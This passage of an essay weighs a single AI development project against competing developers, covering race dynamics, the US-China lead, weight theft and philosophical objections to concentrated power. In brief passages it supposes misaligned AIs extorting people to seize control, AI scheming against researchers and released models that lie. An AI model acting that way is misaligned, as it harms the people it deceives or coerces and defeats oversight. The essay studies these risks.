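Waiting makes AI safer only if people learn more about safety in the meantime. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge doesn't grow, going slower only adds months with dangerous systems, and even labs under a common rule wouldn't slow down. If knowledge does grow, the freedom to stop at the right moment could be very valuable. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 months of the 18-month race, when a developer with a rival close behind would find it hardest to stop. A national project might have the same problem if it still had competitors abroad.

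The models mostly assume that a lone developer would use its freedom to slow down, so they offer little evidence that it would. The lone team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has no reason to hurry, but real leaders could have several. They might want revenue, cures for diseases, or a success before the next election, or they might think the danger is small. In Gan's scenario, most of the benefit comes from being willing to wait for several years. If the common rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the risk would be 47 percent instead of 6.

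The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent. Some of its physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if calculations put the chance above about three in a million. So at least one leader was willing to set a stopping rule during a world war. But the Americans had started the project for fear of a German bomb, and they tested theirs two months after Germany surrendered. This suggests that a project can outlast the rivalry that started it. It doesn't prove that monopolists don't stop, because by then the calculations had reassured the Americans about the risk of ignition, and they were still fighting Japan.

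How a project becomes the only one also matters. If a government shut down every developer except the leader, the people left in charge would be the ones who had moved fastest, and they may not be the most likely to slow down.

### More developers, more chances for a mistake

Another argument for one project would apply even if nobody were in a hurry. Each independent developer adds another chance of a fatal mistake.

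One kind of mistake is misjudging the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom could take some step that affects the rest. If they each follow their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because it only takes one person who is too optimistic. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. For example, suppose an AI system is too dangerous to release, and each developer that has it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it is safe. The chance of a release is then 10 percent with one developer and 41 percent with five who judge independently.

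As a remedy, "The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. A merger would be one way to apply it to AI, but perhaps not the best. If the five developers agreed to release a system only when at least three of them thought it was safe, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a lone developer. The gain comes from several independent opinions, which a single project might lose.

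The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, and points out that the three philosophers concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but a weaker reason to ignore the curse when a single error could be irreversible.

A system might also turn out badly even if everyone judged it sensibly. In the online discussion of Davidson's note with Hadshar, the reader who disputed Davidson's definition of centralisation compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn. Some of the balls are misaligned AIs, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. If one bad ball can cause a catastrophe, people should draw as few balls as they can, inspect each one carefully, and use the good ones for research that makes later draws safer. With a 5 percent risk per draw, five independent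 draws carry a total risk of about 23 percent.

But developers use similar methods. If the main danger is a flaw that all their systems share, five systems may be hardly riskier than one. Besides, the risk depends on how many systems are built, and one project could build many. A monopoly would be safer only if it built fewer systems, or built them more carefully, than competing developers would.

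### A single point of failure

Davidson replied that one developer that worked out how to align AI might save the rest, because it could share the method or use its own AI to expose and counter dangerous AIs. If a monopoly failed to align its AI, there would be no other developer to help.

Suppose each project independently has a 40 percent chance of building a safe AI. With five projects, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1 percent chance that they all do. Five projects would therefore be far better than one if one safe AI could protect the world from four unsafe ones, but far worse if a single unsafe AI could ruin everything.

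This disagreement is about whether attack is easier than defence. The reader thought it was, because people are easy to kill and an AI might need to extort only a few of them to gain control. Davidson, writing in 2024, thought that one good project would be enough to protect everyone from the bad ones for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. If that is right, the survival case for a single project gets stronger as AI improves.

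Independent developers may also notice mistakes that any one of them would miss. Polborn gives the example of an early hydrogen bomb test that produced two and a half times the expected yield because the designers had wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as nearly inert. A single AI project could have separate teams check each other's work using different methods, but the teams would all still depend on the same management for their budgets.

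### Competition on safety, and inside a project

Competition can also reward safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition needn't make AI less safe, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Hadshar and Davidson say there could be "races to the top" as well as to the bottom. A company whose AI agents kept deleting customers' files would soon lose those customers to a rival, while a monopoly would be under less pressure to fix the problem.

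Commercial incentives work best for preventing failures that customers notice and suffer individually. If a company halved its chance of causing human extinction, its rivals' customers would benefit as much as its own, so nobody would have a selfish reason to pay it more. Nobody could sue it after an extinction, either. Some research helps prevent both kinds of failure, since an AI that reliably does what people ask is more useful and probably less likely to take over. But I expect markets to be much better at preventing deleted files than AI takeover.

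If AI companies merged, their research groups would still compete for chips, promotions and credit. In 1952 the US government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to compete with the first, at Los Alamos.

Five teams inside one project may have much less enmity (e) than five separate companies, because colleagues can share in a success. Under the race formula, with μ = 1 and e = 0.2, all five would take every precaution. If their managers promised the whole of next year's budget to whichever team finished first, e would rise and they would race again. The managers could also order every team to meet the same safety standard, whereas separate companies would need a regulator for that.

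### One project or none?

So far the comparison has been between one project and several, but someone who cared only about survival might prefer none. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the best available precautions gave a safety level of only 0.8, even a lone team would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Not building the AI would avoid that risk.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has argued both for a single authorised project and for a ban on superintelligence. In 2023 Miotti co-wrote the proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have been the only body in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*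 (Miotti, September 2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The two positions have a lot in common, since the 2023 proposal also depended on a ban, but it exempted the consortium.

A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argues that no state gains from anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Whether governments would agree depends on how much they fear losing. In the model behind *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and W is less than 0.15, a country should prefer losing safely to racing, even if it were certain to win the race. If it expects the winner to subjugate it, W is close to 1, and a ban will be much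 harder to sustain.

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that a ban might lead back to a monopoly. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Ball asks how anyone could prove superintelligence was safe without first building it. A ban that ended only with such a proof would require an approved place to build it, presumably controlled by governments that already have armies and police. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". This is a good objection to a temporary ban of that kind. A permanent ban would need no approved builder, but it would also give up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do.

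Allowing a single project isn't obviously easier to enforce than a complete ban. To keep the project exclusive, somebody must be able to stop everyone else from building a rival, and a complete ban would mean stopping just one more developer. Supporters of a single project therefore need a reason to think that exempting it makes people safer. They might say that the project's AI would help to detect and defend against illegal systems, or that any ban will eventually fail and it would be better for a careful developer to build frontier AI first. The second reason depends on evidence that the project would be careful.

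## Would one American or Western project ease the race with China?

If the United States merged its AI developers, they would stop racing each other, but the merged project would still have Chinese competitors. It could be more careful only if it had a longer lead over China and its leaders were willing to use that lead for safety. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson write that a merger could shorten the lead or make leaders less willing to use it for safety.

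### How a merger could change the lead

A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still finish first. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect the US to race less the further ahead of China it is. A merger could lengthen the lead by pooling computing power that the companies now use separately. The project would reach each level of capability sooner and could then pause for longer when its systems became dangerous.

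But China might centralise too, and might be better at it. The merged American project might also be slower than the companies it replaced, because of bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. The table shows how these effects could combine, using invented numbers for the months each country needs to build a dangerous system.

| What happens | US | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 | 30 | 6 |
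| The merger speeds up the US, and China doesn't respond | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| The merger speeds up both countries | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| The merger slows the US, and China doesn't respond | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| The merger slows the US, and China speeds up | 27 | 24 | −3 |

If the merger speeds up both countries equally, the US gains no extra time to pause, and the world has six months less to learn how to control the system.

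China could also try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. To China, a large American lead could look like "a closing window". This is a problem for the case for merging, because the long lead that would let the US relax might also provoke China. A lead held by several American companies could provoke China too, but a national project would be a more obvious signal.

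Even a project with a long lead might not use it to pause. A government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would struggle to justify pausing while China caught up. In the online discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a reader pointed out that a government might instead merge them to make AI safe, which should alarm China less. The reply was that this seemed much less likely, given how much Americans already talked about beating China. The US-China commission's call for a program "racing to" AGI supports that reply.

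If its leaders did want to stop, a single project could do so more easily because fewer people would have to agree. Researchers who saw early signs that an AI was scheming against them could then investigate before anyone built a more capable one.

### How long is the lead in 2026?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If he is right, a merged project could pause for a few months at most.

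*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best public models whose weights are secret. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score on an index of general capability that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days.

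Other measures give China a longer lag. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. On hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examined GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had roughly held. On three simulated networks, Moonshot's model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

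The gap also changes quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October, it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a different index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), on the Chinese site Phoenix News, reported that it was three points behind the best closed model on the same index. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

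These figures compare public models, so they could overstate or understate the American lead if one country's developers have better ones they haven't released. They also don't show how long China would take to catch up if the US stopped. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. If Chinese progress depends heavily on this, an American pause would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than the current lag suggests. But Moonshot attributes the big improvement in its earlier Kimi K3 to its own design innovations, and 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

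Bauschard objects that a lead on an index may not matter much. Drones also need factories, minerals and trained soldiers, and a small advantage might disappear with the next release. A government should worry instead about a specific gap, such as China being able to attack American infrastructure with software that the US can't detect or stop. If Bauschard is right, the US could sometimes lose the top spot in a ranking without much danger, and could pause for longer than Amodei's rule allows.

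Still, a pause of three to eight months would be short. In Gan's model, even a delay of up to a year left most of the risk in place. A merger would therefore provide most of the safety that a true monopolist could have only if it greatly lengthened the lead or brought about an agreement with China.

### Would a slower project be safer?

Hadshar and Davidson originally counted bureaucracy against a merger, since it might let China catch up. In the discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that centralising would probably "massively slow down" AI progress, and that this was the most important consideration. If he is right, the slowdown could favour a merger, because researchers would have more time to work out how to control AI.

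Wentworth's example was nuclear fusion. Many groups tried different designs in the 1960s, but most of the funding then went to ever larger tokamaks, which confine hot gas in a ring-shaped magnetic field, and progress became very slow. Another reader thought Wentworth had cause and effect backwards, and that fusion research centralised because the problem was hard and good enough magnets and materials didn't exist yet.

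The Manhattan Project seems to show that a government programme can be fast, but Wentworth replied that hardly anyone in the West had been working on the bomb before it. That slightly overstates the point, since Britain already had a programme, but AI is certainly different because companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. A government would be replacing organisations that work. One reader added that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging, which the best-run of several competing companies would probably make better than a lone project would. Another reader thought a monopoly might instead be faster, because it could charge customers more and pay researchers less.

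Hadshar and Davidson conceded that slowness could reasonably be seen as a benefit, but they opposed slowing everything down through bureaucracy, which also makes people less competent. They seem right, because the same paperwork that delayed a training run could delay the safety research meant to accompany it. In the fourth row of the table, the merger delays the first dangerous system by three months but also cuts the American lead from six months to three. A month's pause late in development, when researchers can study a nearly dangerous system, is probably worth more than a month's delay at the start.

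### Criminals, spies and stolen weights

A lead is worth much less if China can steal the model. Merging the companies would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and the project would have a bigger budget and more help from the government. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and China might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might also employ more people than the companies it replaced, which would give spies more people to recruit. In a made-up example from the online discussion, a national project with 1,000 staff replaces three companies with 100 each.

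A reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. If a thief has a 50 percent chance of robbing a single project, and an independent 50 percent chance against each of three, the chance that at least one of the three is robbed is 88 percent. Even if dividing the effort lowered the thief's chance against each project to 33 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be 70 percent. To match the single project, each of the three would have to cut its risk to about 21 percent.

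Hadshar and Davidson replied that the three don't have to match it, as long as they are secure enough. They expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a standard designed to resist the most capable states. The government could provide this security itself or require companies to pay for it, though inspectors might find it hard to check whether companies had complied.

Another reader thought the comparison should hold capability fixed. China would want a given model equally badly whoever had built it, so a merger could only make theft harder. Hadshar and Davidson replied that the merger itself would convince China that AI mattered more. If the US put everything into one project, China would conclude that the US was trying to dominate the world and that it, too, should commit fully to AI. The reader found this plausible.

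The effect of a merger on theft may therefore depend on who is trying to steal the weights. Better defences would keep out most criminals and smaller states, whose motive to steal them wouldn't change much. China has some of the world's best spies, and a merger would give it a stronger motive to use them. So Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to keep it from China.

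In 2026 the first of those benefits looks smaller than it did when they wrote. Criminals who can't steal the best American model can download a Chinese one that is a few months behind, remove its safeguards, and keep it for good. A Western merger could stop American companies from publishing weights, but not Chinese companies such as Moonshot. The merger would still protect the newest capabilities for those few months, which could matter if defenders used the time to fix the weaknesses the new models had found.

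### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US government can impose common rules on American companies, but not on Chinese ones. Hadshar and Davidson therefore thought the case for combining the American and Chinese efforts was probably stronger than the case for merging only the American ones, although a joint project would lose most of the security benefits. They also thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to one.

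So far the two countries have agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake and Washington needed to explain that it wasn't an attack.

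Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, without explaining what it meant. The US had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

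The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had reached a more specific understanding, that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

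Even a written version of the understanding would leave the race much as it is, because it covers who makes military decisions. A country could honour it while building superintelligence as fast as possible. To slow the race, the two governments would have to limit what they train and be able to check on each other.

### Unclear, but probably harmful

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. They don't expect it to reduce the risk of AI takeover significantly, since China would probably race harder, and regulation could control much of the racing between American companies without a merger.

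That guess depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at under 10 percent. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 10 percent should reject the merger, because it would lower that risk by only two points, but someone who puts it at 50 percent should accept, because it would lower the risk by ten.

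One reader thought the whole argument depended on this low estimate. The reply was that a higher estimate wouldn't settle whether to merge, because a merger that made the race with China worse could increase the risk of takeover. A pessimist about AI has more at stake in the decision, but still needs to know whether a merger would raise or lower that risk.

Hadshar and Davidson list several other ways they could be wrong. It might be possible to secure one project but not several. Regulation might fail to restrain American companies, since good regulation is hard and the field is new. China might lack the computing power to respond to a merger, so the American lead would grow. Somebody might design a single project that reliably shared its technology and couldn't help anyone stage a coup, or a merger might turn out to be inevitable, though they doubt it. They also warn that a well-run single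 project and well-regulated competition both depend on a competent US government, so a government that couldn't manage one might not manage the other.

Davidson later became more worried about racing. The reader who had compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the reader, used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers to reward safety, though he doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

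## Why might concentrated control be a failure even if everyone survives?

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. How much power the merged project would have depends on what it could do with its AI. It might have no more power than a large utility company, or it might be able to govern the world. If it could govern the world, the people running it would need the kind of right to rule that governments need.

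### How an AI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, explains how a single project could lead to concentrated control. It assumes that developers can make AGI follow the principles they give it, so somebody has to choose those principles. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say, including when the principles are unclear or somebody wants to change them. By default, the board would then control the AGI and the later systems the project builds.

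The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. If the explosion is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else has far weaker AI. Forethought thinks this could give the project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could dominate the world. Such a project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could force it to give power back, though it could later choose to, for example by publishing the model weights.

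The project would have more power if AI improved faster, if the rapid improvement lasted longer, and if the project relied less on outsiders. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but can't say how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be. If bottlenecks slow it down, competitors may soon catch up, and existing governments may cope without much trouble.

It also matters who builds the AGI. A company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts that chipmakers need unless it shared the weights. A coalition that included those countries would have fewer opponents and control more of the chip supply. So a project with more members might treat its members more fairly,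 but would be harder for anyone outside to resist.

Competition wouldn't necessarily prevent concentrated control, because one of several competing projects could still gain it by building AGI first. A rival six months behind is a useful check if the intelligence explosion takes years, but not if it takes weeks. An exclusive project would have no such rival in either case.

### A monopolist who treats everyone well

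The usual objections to concentrated control are about its consequences. A ruler who needs nobody's cooperation has less reason to consider other people, and ambitious people will try to take the ruler's place. A world with one centre of power might also become less varied, with fewer people free to try other ways of living. These worries are serious, but they are predictions, and a supporter of a single project could answer them by finding better leaders.

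To see whether anything else is wrong with concentrated control, suppose none of the predictions come true. A founder's company is the first to build superintelligence, and it does so without deceiving or attacking anyone. She shares the profits with everyone alive, cures diseases, and lets people live however they like. Elected governments carry on as before, except that they can't build a rival AI or take control of hers. She never threatens anyone, and she will leave her position to somebody just as kind.

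Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, gives a reason to call the founder's world a failure even if everyone survives: she dominates everyone in it. Pettit thinks people are free in a choice only if nobody else controls it, and that someone who could interfere at will has control even without interfering. The Roman republicans similarly thought that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree. In the founder's world, a newspaper can criticise her only because she lets it. Even if she wishes she didn't have this power, the newspaper still depends on her goodwill.

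Under Pettit's "eyeball test," people are free if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The philosopher Richard Arneson, who rejects Pettit's conclusion, imagines a troll under a bridge who could stop people from crossing but is certain never to, and everyone knows this. The troll dominates these people by Pettit's definition, yet they seem to pass the test because they could look it in the eye.

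The founder is harder to trust than the troll because nobody can be certain what she will do. She could reassure people by training her AI to refuse any order to interfere with them, but they would still depend on her will if she could later retrain it. If she couldn't, they would be safe from her changing her mind but would live permanently under rules she alone had chosen. Pettit wants the people themselves to be able to amend the basic rules of government, with safeguards against any group using an amendment to gain power over the rest.

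#### Being somebody's inferior

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that people can ever be free of others' power to interfere, because enough of your neighbours acting together could always lock you in your house. He thinks people's real objection is to being below someone else in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Wilson (2024), in a review of Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, explains that the argument begins with an ideal state that meets all of its people's needs and never violates their rights. Most people would think that even this state had to justify itself. Kolodny thinks this is because it still puts some people above others. The founder is in much the same position as the rulers of that state.

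Many inequalities of power are harmless. According to Wilson, Kolodny thinks they matter less when they are brief, easy to escape or limited to a few matters, or when the same people are equals in some other relationship. A driving instructor can give a learner orders, but only about driving, and the learner can find another instructor. The founder's power is permanent and covers nearly everything, and nobody can escape it by moving to another country.

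Kolodny sets further requirements for governments, which are also hard to escape. Officials should have no more discretion than their job needs, and everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence them. The people should be able to choose their highest officials, overrule them and give them directions. The founder could follow opinion polls on every decision, but she could also stop whenever she liked. Kolodny says explicitly in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025) that a decision can be correct, and even be the one that officials should make, without being democratic.

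The weakest point in this argument, as Kolodny recognises, is that a hierarchy might be acceptable if everyone receives equal consideration, which the founder does give them. To object to her on Kolodny's grounds, you have to think that having a say matters even if you would be treated just as well without one.

#### Having a say in what affects you

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. This improves the weather in some countries and worsens storms in others. Even if every American approved of the plan, the principle would give everyone else a claim to be heard.

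Robert Goodin, a political theorist, defends a strong version in which everyone whom a decision might affect can vote on it through representatives. His chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, explains why people usually vote with their neighbours instead. People who live near each other tend to interact often, deeply and with near certainty, on many matters. These interactions make it worth deciding things together, and distance matters only because it used to be a good guide to them. People can now greatly affect others on the far side of the world, so Goodin thinks they should vote with them too. On this view, the founder owes everyone on Earth a say, because her AI affects all their lives.

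She might reply that she only makes people better off. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich consider a similar reply from philanthropists. The Gates Foundation gave about $100 million to fight HIV and AIDS in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. But infant and maternal mortality rose, and some people blame the foundation for drawing health workers away from primary care with higher pay. Fung and Gray report that Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the foundation should have given people in Botswana a say even if it had done no harm. Deciding what is good for other adults without involving them fails to respect them as people who can judge for themselves.

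The principle faces good objections. Robert Dahl, who gave it its best-known modern form, repeated a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in American elections. Anna Stilz argues that outsiders' votes could stop a community from governing itself by its own values, and that a vote is often poor protection anyway, because minorities lose. The girl in the Azerbaijani village would have one vote among billions. Laura Valentini thinks being affected isn't enough, and people earn a say by contributing to a shared arrangement. Her view might give more people a claim on AI than it seems to, since developers trained their models on the writing of a large part of humanity.

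Goodin's argument is also limited to who should vote. Other principles are needed to show that people should decide by voting at all, so the argument won't persuade someone who thinks the founder should simply get on with curing diseases.

#### Nobody put her in charge

Another complaint is that nobody authorised the founder to rule. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' article *Democracy* describes one view of political legitimacy, on which coercion is acceptable only if the people subject to it are recognised as makers of the rules. The founder's ban on rival AIs binds everyone, but she made it herself. The millions of people who chose to buy her products did not, by doing so, agree to let her govern them.

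This complaint would be the easiest to fix. Suppose she held a fair worldwide referendum, without using her AI to persuade anyone, and most people voted to let her rule for life. She would have some authorisation, but nobody could remove her afterwards, so by Pettit's standard she would still dominate people. Conversely, a ruler who took power without permission and then submitted to regular elections would dominate people less, but would have had no right to take power.

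### Can good results justify the power?

Arneson (2009), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, quotes a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, "things belong to people who are good for them". Arneson is an instrumentalist, someone who judges a political system entirely by its results. Most instrumentalists support democracy because it usually works best, but they would have no further objection to the founder's rule if it produced the best results.

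In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Arneson imagines five strangers who are stuck high on a mountain and must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers and are stronger than the other two, who know nothing about climbing but want an equal vote on the route. The mountaineers refuse and make them follow. Arneson thinks the mountaineers are right, because nobody has a right to take part in decisions if their participation would make the decisions worse and put other people in danger. He still sides with the mountaineers when he supposes that the descent takes the rest of their lives.

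In another example, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach. The sunbathers can save everyone, but only if they obey the few people there who have lifeguard training. Arneson thinks the sunbathers have a duty to obey because they have a duty to help. A supporter of one AI project could similarly argue that if a careful developer needed everyone else to stop, they would have a duty to obey.

Arneson also argues that people who care about domination or equality might sometimes have to accept undemocratic rule. Suppose a government as harmless as the troll stops private citizens from bullying each other, and no democratic government could. People would be under the government's power, but they would escape much worse treatment from their neighbours. By analogy, the founder might protect people from a hundred smaller tyrants who each have their own AIs. Arneson adds that democracy can create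 hierarchies too, imagining a society like mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, where everyone can vote and a permanent Protestant majority uses its votes to keep Catholics down.

These examples show that other things can matter more than having a vote, but they give little support to an actual AI monopoly. The mountaineers have brought people down safely before, while nobody has experience of guiding a world through the arrival of superintelligence. Running such a project well also takes good moral judgement, not just technical skill, and Arneson admits that nobody knows how to construct a neutral test of moral judgement. Arneson thinks experts should have power only if this would lead to better results than the alternatives, not because expertise gives them a right to rule.

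An instrumentalist may have strong reasons to oppose a single project. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, defends democracy as the least dangerous political order, because it is the one that a particular person or group is least likely to capture and use only for themselves. The example of the founder leaves out this danger by assuming that she and her successors will always be kind. People deciding whether to allow a real project can't assume that, and would have to weigh the chance that a worse person takes over against any reduction in the risk of extinction.

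### Don't states and companies already have this power?

A supporter of one project might say that a monopoly on frontier AI need not be illegitimate, because every state already claims a monopoly on force. Hardly anyone thinks this makes all states illegitimate, and most people think it makes them safer.

As part of his defence of the state, Pettit argues that a state doesn't dominate its people just by existing, because nobody designed or keeps in place the worldwide system that leaves people no choice but to live under some state. That system grew out of countless separate actions. This argument wouldn't cover an exclusive AI project, because somebody would have to decide to make it exclusive and keep it that way.

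Pettit also argues that a state can avoid dominating its people if they control how it uses its power. Besides elections, this requires courts and fixed rights that limit what officials can do, and a free press and a right to protest that let people challenge them. A state passes Pettit's "tough-luck test" if people who dislike a law can reasonably think they were merely unlucky, because the system responds to them as much as to anyone else. A person who lost an argument with the founder couldn't think this, because only the founder's opinion counted. An AI project could pass the test only if the people living under its power had this kind of control over it.

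States also limit each other. A dissident can sometimes flee to another country, and other states may ally against a government that attacks its neighbours. A world government would have no other states to limit it, so it would need stronger internal checks on its power than an ordinary state does.

The alternative to one project might be a handful of companies that nobody elected either. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" for slowing AI development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that democracies coordinate with China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed much of this but asked why the people racing to build AI should set the pace.

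Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Anthropic would revise its proposals if they got in its way. Evaluators with desks at Anthropic would either earn as much as its staff, paid by people invested in the company, or earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that without such backing the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

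The charge of self-regulation is a little too strong, since Karpf himself says Amodei also wants the government to make testing and auditing compulsory. But a company that writes the rules for its whole industry has a kind of power over everyone else, even if the rules are good. If five chief executives agree on how fast to build superintelligence, the public has no more say than if one founder decides alone, because customers can't change the pace by switching companies.

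This weakens the case for competition, but the two still aren't equally bad, because rival companies can expose each other's failures and a government can regulate or break up a company that is weaker than it is. Karpf prefers tougher enforcement by public authorities, including the Federal Trade Commission, and such enforcement doesn't require a monopoly. If the winner will rule the world, Forethought prefers a government-led project to a private one, because company boards were never meant to govern and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders.

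### Accountable to whom?

These arguments apply to projects that are unaccountable to some of the people under their power, which includes nearly every project anyone has proposed. They are not objections to having only one project. If everyone in the world had equal and effective control over a single project, it wouldn't dominate them or make them anyone's inferior, and they would all have a say in it.

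A project that answered to Congress and the American courts might be acceptable to Americans. To everyone else, it would differ from the founder's company only in having more people in charge. Kolodny also points out that two people can be unequal because one has more power than the other over third parties. An American voter would have a small share in running the world and a Kenyan voter would have none, so even ordinary people would no longer be equals. A coalition of democracies would still leave out billions of people, though fewer than a single country would.

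Forethought gives a reason to worry less about leaving out most of the world. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. This comparison makes sense if the aim is to represent many moral views, but the people left out can still object that they have no say, however many others do.

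The all-affected principle has the widest reach. Read strictly, it counts against every national project, but it also counts against most national decisions about trade, pollution or war, so it isn't a special reason to reject an AI monopoly. Fung and Gray describe weaker versions, in which outsiders could speak before a council, or decision-makers would have to review how their plans affect them. A coalition could offer these without giving the whole world a vote. Whether that is enough should depend on how much power the project has. Consultation seems reasonable for a project that sells useful software but inadequate for one that can disarm other countries.

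Authorisation is also partly a matter of degree. A treaty that many countries had freely signed would be better than a company's decision, but no existing body can give permission on behalf of all humanity. Melissa Williams argues that people first have to create an institution able to make binding decisions for them, and that the all-affected principle doesn't show them how.

Domination may be the hardest problem to solve, because people must keep control of the project after it becomes more powerful than they are. If its leaders could lose an election and stay in office without penalty, voters would have only as much control as the leaders allowed. A project could begin with everyone's consent and come to dominate them without any change to its charter, particularly if insiders seized control of its AI.

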